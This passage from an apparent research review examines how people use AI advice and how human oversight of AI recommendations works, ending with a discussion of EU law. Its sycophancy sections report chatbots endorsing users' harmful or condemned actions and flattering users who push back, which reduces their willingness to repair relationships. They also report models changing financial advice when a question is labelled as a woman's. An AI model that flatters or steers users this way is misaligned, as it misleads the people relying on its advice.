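Following the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being. The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one score. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower, relative to their starting point, than people who had discussed hobbies. At the follow-up, the gap was 0.02 and could have been zero. Giving the system access to personal information slightly improved the follow-up score, but only to the level of the hobby group. By the follow-up, between 6% and 8% of participants had crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety, at similar rates in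 every group.

People who followed the advice reported feeling better than those who did not. The same was true in the hobby group, so people who are ready to change something may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Three weeks is also too short to judge most career advice, because a person who applied for a different kind of job in the first week might not have had an interview by then.

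The trial used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and people now use much newer models. If the advice were better, it would be less worrying that so many people follow it. A more persuasive chatbot with a longer memory might lead more people to follow its advice even if the advice were no better.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Most of the advice in the British trial was safe by professional standards, but safe advice can still be what people want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 chatbots endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time and the chatbots "48% more", which could mean either 58% or 87%. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the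 chatbots sided with the poster in 51% of the cases where the community had ruled against the poster.

The comparison on the Reddit posts is biased against the chatbots. The researchers picked posts that the community had condemned, which fixed the human approval rate at zero, so the chatbots' rate could not be lower. Even so, approving of half the posts is a lot. The chatbots also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

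Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined themselves in a written dilemma where most Reddit users had blamed the person, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what that person had done. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat. Half talked to a model that endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots do, and half to one that did not. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much a flattering reply changed these ratings.

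| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Written dilemma, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Half of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

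A person deciding alone can discount advice because it comes from a machine, or notice flattery and go elsewhere. Neither defence worked well. Participants trusted replies less when the researchers labelled them as AI, but the flattering replies shifted their judgment just as much. In the live chat, people rated the flattering model about 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to return to it, and some called it objective or honest.

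Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies with disapproving ones and had no neutral group, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in willingness to apologise may therefore come from criticism increasing it rather than flattery reducing it. In the live chat, nobody knew who had been at fault, so the advice may have been good for participants who were in the right and became less willing to apologise.

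There is strong evidence that one flattering reply changes what people believe and intend immediately afterwards, since the effect appeared in all three experiments and in the letters. The evidence about what happens next is much weaker, because the researchers did not follow the relationships over time. A quarrel with a friend is also usually easier to repair than a resignation is to reverse.

In *AI is so sycophantic there’s a Reddit channel called ‘AITA’*, a report for the Associated Press, O'Brien (2026) says that none of the companies commented directly on the study when it came out, though Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy. Anthropic's own figures, published a month later, show that its model was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations in which users pushed back, and in 9% of those in which they did not. A user who checks sound advice by arguing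 with the chatbot may therefore get worse advice. O'Brien describes a more useful tactic from an AI Security Institute working paper, which is to turn a statement into a question. For example, "Should I resign?" is less likely to get a flattering answer than "I think I should resign."

### What advice did for people looking for work

Ratings and intentions are easier to collect than results. Two large French trials checked employment records to see whether advice helped people find jobs.

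*Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?* (Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of Bob Emploi, a free website from a non-profit organisation. The site used the public employment service's data to suggest occupations and places. It also offered planning help, reminders and interview tips, but did not list vacancies. In 2017, the researchers randomly chose 56.3% of 212,277 job seekers to receive three emails about the site and an invitation to an information session. Of those chosen, 27.2% opened an account or attended a session, compared with 0.2% of the control group.

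Over the next 18 months, the invitation had no detectable effect on whether people found work or how long they were unemployed. The researchers could rule out a gain of more than 0.4 percentage points in the share who found any job, and a reduction of more than two days in unemployment. If those limits apply to everyone invited, the limit for actual users is higher, because most people who received an invitation never used the site:

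largest effect on users = largest effect of the invitation / difference in use = 0.4/0.27 ≈ 1.5 points

A gain of one point among users could therefore have gone unnoticed, but not a gain of five.

Users took some of the advice. They were a little more likely to use their contacts and to follow up with employers after applying, and people in the invited group were 2.4 percentage points more likely to meet their caseworker. They felt better supported, though slightly less motivated. They did not search for longer or look at different occupations or places. In the control group, 69.3% had been too optimistic about how soon they would find work, and the site's assessment of each user's prospects did not lower that proportion.

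Bob Emploi had unusually good data for 2017, and its advice was harmless. Its users would have rated it well, but it didn't get them jobs. *Can a Digital Job Search Coach Reduce Unemployment?* (2026), a later version of the study, suggests that coaching may need to come with specific job recommendations.

Crépon and colleagues thought such advice fell short because everyone got the same kind. Their trial covered the 52,465 people who had completed the October 2023 survey. At the end of the survey, some received a standard message naming four other occupations to consider. The researchers also wrote a motivational message for the pessimists. It said that half of job seekers spend at least ten hours a week searching, and encouraged people to aim for better-paid jobs. For those whose minimum acceptable wage was below the median for their occupation and region, it also gave that median as a target.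 The researchers did not send this message to optimists, for fear of making them more overconfident.

A month later, pessimists who had been offered the motivational message spent 0.9 hours a week more looking for work than the control group, and their minimum acceptable wage was 1.9% higher. Only about a quarter of the sample answered the survey that produced these figures, but employment records covered nearly everyone. In those records, 40.7% of the pessimists in the control group found work within a year, and offering the motivational message raised this by 2.2 percentage points. Since roughly a third of those offered the message declined to see any message, the gain for those who read it was probably about 3.5 points.

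That is a good result for a few sentences at the end of a survey, but it is weaker evidence for matching the message to the person. The standard message, supposed to be wrong for pessimists, raised their employment by 1.8 points, and the gap between 2.2 and 1.8 is far too small to distinguish from chance. Pessimists sent more unsolicited applications to firms rather than applying to the occupations the message named, and the jobs they found were somewhat less likely to be permanent.

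The evidence for matching is stronger on pay. Among pessimists who had been asking for less than the median, those offered the motivational message took jobs paying 4% more relative to their original minimum than the control group did, while the standard message made almost no difference. Those offered the motivational message were also 5.3 percentage points more likely than the control group to earn more than that minimum, but this estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and the standard message produced a similar increase of 4.4 points. All the pay results exclude people who found no job.

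Among optimists already applying through the service's website, the standard message increased applications to the suggested occupations by 21% and all applications to posted vacancies by 11%. But optimists who received the message were no more likely to find work within a year. An employment service that judged its advice by how many people followed it would have counted the optimists as the success and overlooked the pessimists, who ignored the suggestions and did slightly better. Neither trial measured whether the people who gained did so at the expense of other job seekers.

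### The people who never ask

Rejecting good advice is harder to study, because the researcher has to know that the advice was good. Drug insurance for older Americans nearly meets this condition, since software can add up what each plan would cost for the medicines a person already takes. People can also change plans every year, whereas most major decisions are harder to revise.

*How Do Consumers Interact with Digital Expert Advice?* (Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale, 2024) reports a randomized trial of such software with patients of a Californian medical group. One group saw an analysis of what each plan would cost them personally. Another saw the same analysis with an expert recommendation, and a control group saw neither. *Can machine based advice help you make better financial decisions*, a summary from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that 38% of people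 who received the recommendation changed plans, compared with 28% of the control group. The analysis alone made no significant difference.

SIEPR puts the average saving at about $71 a month with the recommendation and $18 without it. The $71 is hard to attribute to the extra switching. If all of it came from the additional tenth of participants who switched, each of them would have saved about $700 a month. Even if it came from everyone in the group who changed plans, each would have saved nearly $190 a month. The switching rates are more reliable, and they are enough to show that the recommendation influenced people.

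It was hard to get people to use the tool. The researchers invited nearly 30,000 people, and 1,185 took part. Stanford's business school reports that participants were more comfortable with technology than the people who stayed out (Stanford GSB, 2019). Even among participants, those the researchers expected to respond most to the advice were less likely to seek it, according to the working paper, *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* (2019). Polyakova concluded that putting the tool online would not help the people with the worst plans.

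This is fairly good evidence that useful advice fails to reach people who would benefit. It is not quite evidence of algorithm aversion, since someone who never opens the tool has not considered its advice and rejected it. Luettgau and colleagues saw no sign of aversion among people who had already started using a chatbot. When people decide alone, with no caseworker to raise the subject, they may lose more from advice they never see than from advice they reject.

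### Asking a chatbot about money

Chatbots avoid part of this problem because people already use them. Taha Choukhmane, an economist at MIT, and three colleagues tested whether chatbots' financial advice would leave people better off. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* reports that the researchers asked 1,000 adults to write their own questions about spending and investing, put the questions to recent models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3 Flash), and simulated what would happen if people followed the answers from age 22 to 89. They compared the results with what people do now and with the advice the models gave when economists wrote the questions.

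The chatbots' advice was to save while working, hold diversified share funds, and reduce exposure to shares after 45. In the simulation, almost everyone over 30 who followed this advice built up a sizable reserve. The researchers had not expected such good advice in response to the questions people wrote. In one typical question, the user asked where to invest a first $50 followed by $25 a month, but did not mention their age, income or debts.

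The models' advice was worse when something went wrong. After a job loss, it called for cutting spending too sharply, even for people who had saved for one. It also let investments drift from the intended mix. Detailed questions improved the advice but did not fully prevent the drift.

Advice also varied with the person asking. People who had never used AI for financial advice got answers that would leave them with almost $100,000 (6%) less at age 60 than experienced users. Women would have about $50,000 (4%) less than men. About two thirds of that gap came from differences in how women and men wrote their questions. The other third, about $17,000, came from the models changing their advice when the researchers labelled the same question as a woman's. An auditor who changed only the label would therefore find only a third of the gap.

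Part of the difference may be reasonable. The models recommended fewer shares to women, which means less risk as well as less growth. Choukhmane notes that women and men differ in life expectancy and in how uncertain their incomes are. But a longer retirement also costs more. The woman who receives the advice can't weigh any of this, because she sees only one answer and doesn't know what the models would have recommended to a man.

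These simulated results are promising evidence of benefit, but they depend on the large assumption that people do exactly what the chatbot recommends for 67 years. Real people would follow only some of the advice, and they might panic in a falling market or stop consulting the chatbot for a decade.

### Losing the habit of judging

Relying on software can erode the skill a caseworker builds by placing hundreds of people, but someone who chooses a high school only once has no such skill to lose. If advice weakens people's judgment about major decisions, it probably does so through the many small questions they ask between those decisions, such as how to word a message or whether a pain is serious.

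*How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* reports that students who saw their AI tutor as more sycophantic regulated their own learning less, depended more on the tool and felt less autonomous. Students who felt that the tutor challenged them showed the opposite pattern. These are associations between students' own impressions, so it is unclear which came first. A student who has stopped making an effort may well prefer a tutor that agrees with everything. Even if the tutor is the cause, the findings may not apply to a decision such as whether to accept a job abroad, which is very different from coursework.

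Experiments can establish the direction of causation. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites work by Glickman and Sharot in which interacting with AI altered people's own perceptual, emotional and social judgments, and repeated exchanges amplified their biases. This supports the idea that advice can change how people judge, as well as what they decide at the time, but it does not establish that they become worse at major decisions. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use AI regularly or not at all, follow both groups for years, and then compare how they handled a choice without help.

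### Being steered

In the drug-plan trial, Bundorf and colleagues found evidence that advice can influence people in two ways. It can teach them facts about the options, such as what a plan will cost, and it can change how much they care about each feature. The second effect concerned the researchers. If a person wanted a plan from a familiar insurer and came away caring only about price, the software has changed her preferences, and her old wishes are no longer obviously the right test of whether the advice was good.

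The motivational message in France worked in a similar way. Pessimists searched harder and asked for higher wages, although their beliefs about the job market hardly changed. Crépon and colleagues think the message gave people a new standard to measure themselves against. The wage target was based on what similar job seekers asked for, not what local employers paid. The service meant to help, and the pessimists gained on average, but a recruitment agency that wanted cheaper staff could use the same technique to lower people's expectations.

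Randomized trials therefore provide good evidence that advice can steer people. The evidence that providers use this power against their users is weaker. In Choukhmane's study, products from the investment company Vanguard appeared in 6% of the chatbots' answers, and iShares funds in 3.4%, while fewer than 0.4% of the questions mentioned either. Both sell the kind of diversified fund that the researchers' benchmark favours, so the models may just have been naming sensible examples. But a company could also use chatbots' answers to promote a worse fund.

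Providers have a motive to flatter, since Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer to return to a model that agrees with them. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of companion chatbots, separates harms that researchers have observed from those they infer from a company's incentives, and treats the inferred ones as hypotheses for auditors to check. A single user can't check them. If a system kept naming the same fund, for example, she would see one mention that looked like ordinary advice, and only somebody who compared thousands of answers could notice the pattern.

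## Arranging the work so that people catch errors

An agency that wants its staff to catch a system's errors can change what they see, the order in which they see it, and which cases reach them. Most experiments on these arrangements use tasks with a known right answer, such as reading a tissue sample, because researchers can count the errors immediately. Refugee placement and job advice have no known right answer, so the results are only a rough guide there.

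### What people and systems achieve together

The usual hope is that a person and a system together will decide better than either would alone, which is called complementarity. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested for this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

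Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The agents collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People assisted by AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which means the average assisted person did better than about 70% of unassisted people. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person alone and the AI alone. A little of this shortfall may be another case of the optimizer's curse, because the comparison uses whichever scored higher in each experiment.

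Combinations of a person and an AI did better when the two handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation across very different studies, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. It is still a good reason to ask what information each has before deciding how to combine them.

### Showing how sure the system is

A prediction can come with a range. In the earlier example of the 26 regions, one region had a 48% job rate from 25 past cases and another had 34% from 2,500. A screen could show the first as 28% to 68% and the second as 32% to 36%. A case worker who wanted to place a woman near her sister would then have less reason to think that doing so would hurt her chances of finding a job.

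People respond to information about a system's uncertainty, but often without making better decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted more recommendations when the system displayed high confidence. Their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the system. In other research, hedged wording made people accept less advice overall without helping them tell good advice from bad. Explaining the uncertainty may not help either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's average confidence in their decisions was 5.78 out of 7 both with such an explanation and with none.

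More specific information looks more promising. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that explanations citing particular evidence from a question increased appropriate switching between a person's own answer and the AI's by 12%. A caseworker might likewise learn more from "25 similar cases, all from before the restaurants closed" than from "confidence: 60%".

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran a field experiment at a selective American university to measure what happens when admissions officers aren't shown a model's uncertainty. They built two similarly accurate models that scored applicants from 1 to 10. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applications. For each application, a lottery decided which model's score the officers saw, and the officers did not know which model it came from.

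Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, and the 95% confidence interval extends to roughly 1.1 points, so the data are also consistent with the higher score raising an applicant's chances by a quarter. The researchers nonetheless conclude that decisions hardly depended on the choice of model.

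Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether officers gave the score little weight or relied on it while ignoring small differences. If officers mostly ignored the score, displaying its uncertainty would have made no difference. The university also presented the score as a rough aid for deciding which files to read first, so officers might react more strongly to an explicit recommendation.

### Asking for a judgment first

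An official can record her own answer before seeing the system's recommendation, and then give a final answer. Dutch placement officers, by contrast, currently receive three regions from GeoMatch before they write their own advice.

The main argument for judging first is that people anchor on whatever they see first. The weight of advice measures how far a person moves towards it:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

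If a caseworker puts a man's chance of finding work at 40%, then sees the system's estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight she gave the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it in full.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Their accuracy generally improved, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct first answer for a wrong one from the AI. The AI's estimates influenced the final answers almost as much as the experts' own estimates did. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it increased reliance on the AI and made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

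The study did not test whether judging first prevents such errors, and recording first answers did not prevent these. The first answers are most clearly useful to auditors. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) separates people who drop a right answer for wrong advice from those who keep a wrong answer despite right advice. An auditor who has only an adherence rate cannot tell the first group from people who agreed with the system from the start, or the second from people who rightly rejected bad advice.

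Adding an explanation after the AI's prediction may not help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction, then its explanation. The prediction improved accuracy. The explanation didn't improve it further, but it raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81. People who started out more confident were less likely to adopt conflicting advice, which protects them only if their confidence is justified.

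A related approach is to have software support earlier steps in the decision. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) studied how pilots choose an alternative airport, and concluded that software should help them work through the problem and recommend an answer only near the end. A placement officer could similarly start with a family's medical needs and relatives, and see the predicted job rates afterwards. This takes longer, which matters in an office with forty clients a day.

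### Designing advice around the person's response

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) argue in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* that designers should have a system give the advice that leads to the best final decisions. Which advice does so depends on what the person already knows and when they will follow it. Designers usually have the system recommend whatever it predicts will be best, as though people would always carry out the recommendation.

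They tested this with 1,083 people, who each made hiring decisions about 25 fictional applicants. Participants knew the role each applicant wanted, while the software had data only on the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants.

Of the five type-E applicants, three were good (two engineers and one communications applicant) and two were bad (both in sales), so the most accurate advice for the type as a whole was to hire. But participants needed no help with the engineers, and two of the other three were bad, so a second version of the software advised against hiring type E. Its advice was right for 18 of the 25 applicants, compared with 19 for the first version, but it was more useful to anyone who would hire the engineers anyway.

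| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Most accurate prediction | 76.2% |
| Most accurate prediction, withheld for some types | 78.8% |
| Advice for the roles people were unsure about | 81.6% |
| The same, withheld for some types | 80.1% |

Someone who reasoned perfectly from either the role or the personality type alone would have been right 76% of the time. People with the better-designed advice did better than that, so they achieved complementarity. They rejected the advice in 25.6% of decisions, while people shown the most accurate prediction rejected it in 19.7%, so a manager who chose the version people followed more often would have picked the worse one.

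A chart showed participants every combination of role, type and quality, an advantage caseworkers rarely have. Even so, 376 of the 961 people who received advice wrongly answered a question about their software, and the clear gains were among the other 585. People evidently need to know what the system leaves out.

An agency often won't know what its staff know. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest looking at decisions people made before the system existed, finding the kinds of case they usually got wrong, and recommending the opposite decision in those cases. If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, the simplest version gives advice only for kinds of case where at least half of the unaided decisions were wrong. It assumes that people are at least as likely to follow the advice when they would have been wrong as when they would have been right. The agency must also know which old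 decisions were mistakes, but hiring records don't show how rejected applicants would have done.

### Varying the help by person and case

People differ in how they use advice, so a system could vary the form of its help. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had people choose between two sets of exercises for a fictional patient. For each question, the software gave no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

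The researchers first gave these forms of help to 142 people more or less at random. The software learned from the results which form worked best, depending on the person's knowledge, the type of question, how much the person enjoyed hard thinking, and whether the AI's recommendation was right. The software tended to show good recommendations and withhold bad ones.

In two later experiments, with 316 and 964 people, participants decided more accurately with this adaptive help than when they always saw a recommendation and explanation. In the first, those who enjoyed hard thinking were right 75% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the AI alone. In the second, those who enjoyed it less were right 77% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI.

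The software had an unrealistic advantage, however, because the researchers gave it data on whether each recommendation was right. With that data, a system choosing between two options could just recommend the other one whenever its first choice was wrong. Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, describes this input as the AI's confidence, but a real system would have only an estimate of whether it was right. The experiments are good evidence that people decide better when a system withholds bad advice, but they do not show that a system can identify bad advice.

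Two other findings do not depend on this advantage. When help was behind a button, people who enjoyed hard thinking clicked it 52% of the time, and people who enjoyed it less clicked it 21% of the time. Giving advice only on request, as the Swiss employment offices did, may therefore miss many people in the second group. In the second experiment, people who were less fond of hard thinking learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations, but they also accepted more of the AI's errors. A service that wants its staff to learn may have to accept some worse decisions in the meantime.

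### Offering a short set of options

A system can also rule out the worst options and leave the person to choose among the rest. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,600 people in a game about fighting wildfires. At each step, the system let players choose only among certain burning squares. Players using the system scored about 30% higher than people playing alone and over 2% higher than the AI playing alone.

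The system scores every option, rescales the scores so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1, and keeps those within a distance *ε* of the best. It also adds a small random boost to the other scores to help the researchers find a good value of *ε*. If predicted job rates ranged from 14% to 34%, setting *ε* to 0.1 would keep every region at 32% or above. Setting it to 0 would keep only the top region, and 1 would keep them all. Straitouri and colleagues chose *ε* by trying different values on players, which is easy when a game ends in minutes but would take years with refugee placements.

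Other researchers vary the number of options with the system's uncertainty, usually through conformal prediction. This method uses past cases with known answers to make sets that contain the right answer a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), 450 people did better with such sets than with lists of fixed length. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), with 600 people, found the opposite for familiar kinds of image but an advantage for unfamiliar ones. The sets therefore seem most useful when new cases differ from those the system learned from, but the chosen share is guaranteed only if new cases resemble the past ones used to make the sets.

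A set of options works better if people have to choose from within it, according to *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023). This restriction is risky in a consequential decision, because an officer may know of a job offer in a region the system has removed. Letting her add a region and record the reason helps protect such cases but gives up some of the average benefit. Dutch officers have a similar option and can add up to three regions. Offering at least two options also has value in itself. In *Give Me a Choice* (2024), people with only one option decided faster but felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful.

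### Passing the case on

A system can abstain and send a case to a person, which researchers call deferral. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the usual rule for when consulting an expert is worth the fee. In terms of expected losses, the system should pass a case on if

*L*ₛ > *L*ₚ + *c*

where *L*ₛ is the expected loss if the system decides, *L*ₚ is the expected loss if the person decides, and *c* is the cost of the person's time.

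Suppose a service has to choose between two training courses for a man, and the wrong one would cost him €10,000 in earnings. The system has a 20% chance of choosing wrongly, so its expected loss is €2,000. A caseworker who interviews him has a 15% chance, so her expected loss is €1,500, or €1,600 with the €100 cost of the interview. The system should therefore pass the case to her, which saves €400 on average. If the system's chance of error were below 16%, it should keep the case.

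The system has to estimate its own chance of error, and that estimate is poor when data is sparse. If the true error rate is 20% and the system has only 25 similar past cases, there is about a 42% chance that those cases include four or fewer errors. The system will then estimate its error rate at 16% or lower and keep a case it should have passed to a person. With 2,500 similar cases, this would almost never happen.

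Shrinkage can make matters worse for unusual people. Suppose the system is wrong 10% of the time overall but 40% of the time for a small group, and has five past cases from that group, two of which went wrong. If error rates typically vary between groups by about five percentage points, shrinkage lowers the group's estimate from 40% to about 14%. The system then keeps these cases, at an expected loss of €4,000 each. A cruder rule, which passes on every case with fewer than 100 similar ones, would protect the group but require many more interviews.

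The caseworker's chance of error is just as hard to estimate. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) points out that earlier theory generally assumes the information needed is available or easy to get. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the system has to learn from human feedback that arrives late and covers only some cases. A service also can't assume that its staff are good at cases that are hard for the software. Swiss placement officers had no information about job prospects, so sending them the most uncertain cases would have achieved little.

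Passing on the whole case can also leave the software's information unused. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) considers software that has a patient's vital signs and a doctor who can take an oral history. If either decides alone, the decision may use only part of the information. The software can instead ask the doctor for the missing facts and combine them with the vital signs to make a prediction. An employment service could ask a job seeker whether she has a lift to the depot before removing the vacancy or sending her file to a caseworker. This also works for people who decide on their own, with no official to take over a difficult case.

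### Time, authority and fatigue

None of these procedures will help much if people have no time to use them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four co-design workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests and then designed a better screen for doing so. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades.

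The participants wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with other checkers. Faas and colleagues did not measure whether their designs helped people catch more errors, so the workshops are better evidence of what makes the job bearable than of what makes the checking effective. Making the job more bearable probably helps people catch errors too, since a bored checker is likely to miss things.

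Faas and colleagues also cite four conditions for effective oversight proposed by Sterz and others: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over one's own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. A person can review every case and still lack the power to intervene. A Dutch officer who supports a refugee's wish to live near relatives still needs the decision-maker to agree. Time limits undermine the second condition, knowledge. A caseworker with forty clients and ten vacancies for each would have 72 seconds per vacancy if she did nothing else for eight hours. The competence that European law will require of overseers is of little use at that speed.

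Fatigue and habit threaten the third condition. In Zhang's experiments, people relied too much on AI when decisions were difficult and after using it repeatedly. An agency could shorten shifts or have staff decide some cases without advice, though neither the workshops nor Zhang's experiments tested these measures.

Training on known errors could improve staff's knowledge and alertness. Staff could study past failures, and managers could add practice cases with planted errors to the daily work to measure how many of the errors staff catch. Faults in the data are easy to plant. A manager could blank out part of a family's history, much as the software fault in Allegheny County did, and see within a day who noticed. Poor predictions are much harder to use for training, because the agency may not know for three years that a prediction was wrong.

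## What the law requires of human oversight

How the law classifies the software's output determines whether an agency must give its staff the time, information and authority to check recommendations. European data-protection law distinguishes decisions from advice. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

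If software stopped the clerk's unemployment benefit without human involvement, Article 22 would clearly apply. A list of ten vacancies is probably only advice, because she can ignore it and search for jobs herself, even though it affects which ones she hears about.

### When a score counts as a decision

Companies that sell scores used to argue that they only supplied information and that their customers made the decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, took this position when a woman who had been refused a loan asked about the data behind her score. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

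The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected SCHUFA's argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Article 22 applies to a decision that is solely automated and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The court held that a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

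The judges also wanted to close a gap that could leave applicants without an explanation of their score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, even if nobody complains. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent. In each case, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

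### An official who follows 97% of recommendations

The ruling concerned credit scores, so applying it to an official who receives recommendations is an interpretation rather than settled law. If placement officers in an EU country followed 97% of the software's recommendations, as officers did in the trial in Switzerland, which is outside the EU, that would look like "almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this factual finding made SCHUFA's score a decision. A court would therefore probably give more weight to what officers do than to their written power to refuse.

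However, the overall rate at which officials follow recommendations can be misleading. The German finding was about low scores, which are the ones that hurt people. Suppose an office receives 900 recommendations to approve an application and 100 to reject one. If officials follow all of the approvals and 70 of the rejections, they follow 97% overall but overturn 30 of the 100 recommendations that could do harm. An office that overturned 30 approvals and no rejections would have the same overall rate but a much weaker defence.

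In the Swiss case, the recommendation seems to have had the "determining role" that the CJEU described. Officers accepted randomly drawn cantons as readily as optimised ones, and with 26 cantons to choose from, they could not have arrived at nearly all of those placements independently. Without such evidence, high adherence can also mean that officials would have reached the same conclusion alone.

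The agency would still have two reasonable arguments. First, it runs the software and makes the placement, so it can explain both, and the gap between SCHUFA and the bank does not arise. Second, its officers check files for family ties and medical needs, so the final placement may not be solely automated. The second argument is stronger if officers interview refugees and record why they agree or disagree with the software's recommendation, and weaker if they have no information that could lead them to another region. To avoid the dispute, the agency could seek a law that authorises automated placement with the required safeguards.

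### What overseers must be able to do

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, classifies AI systems primarily by their intended use. Most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many that only make recommendations. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of this category, because human oversight is a duty that follows from the classification and not a factor in it, as datenrecht.ch's *Entwurf der Leitlinien zur Einstufung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen*, a summary of draft EU guidance, explains. Organisations have more reason to add a nominal reviewer under the GDPR, since the reviewer's involvement might take a decision outside Article 22.

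Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies or agencies that develop a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for faults and unexpected results, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse any output, and to stop the system safely.

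To interpret a recommendation correctly, the clerk's caseworker might need to know that a predicted job rate comes from only 25 past cases. Stopping the system could mean going back to an ordinary vacancy search while engineers fix a fault. These duties are proportionate to the risk, so a service can argue about how much each one requires.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. The requirements for authority and support could help a caseworker with forty clients a day, but the article sets no minimum time per case.

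Article 14 requires people to check individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though uses in policing, migration and border control may be exempt. Somebody must be able to override a job or school recommendation, but the law doesn't require anyone to check each one or catch a certain share of errors.

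The duty on automation bias is also narrow. Providers must enable overseers to stay aware of the bias, but awareness does not give overseers more time or better information. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but only the employer can reduce a caseworker's workload.

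In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened a separate training duty that covers all AI systems. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

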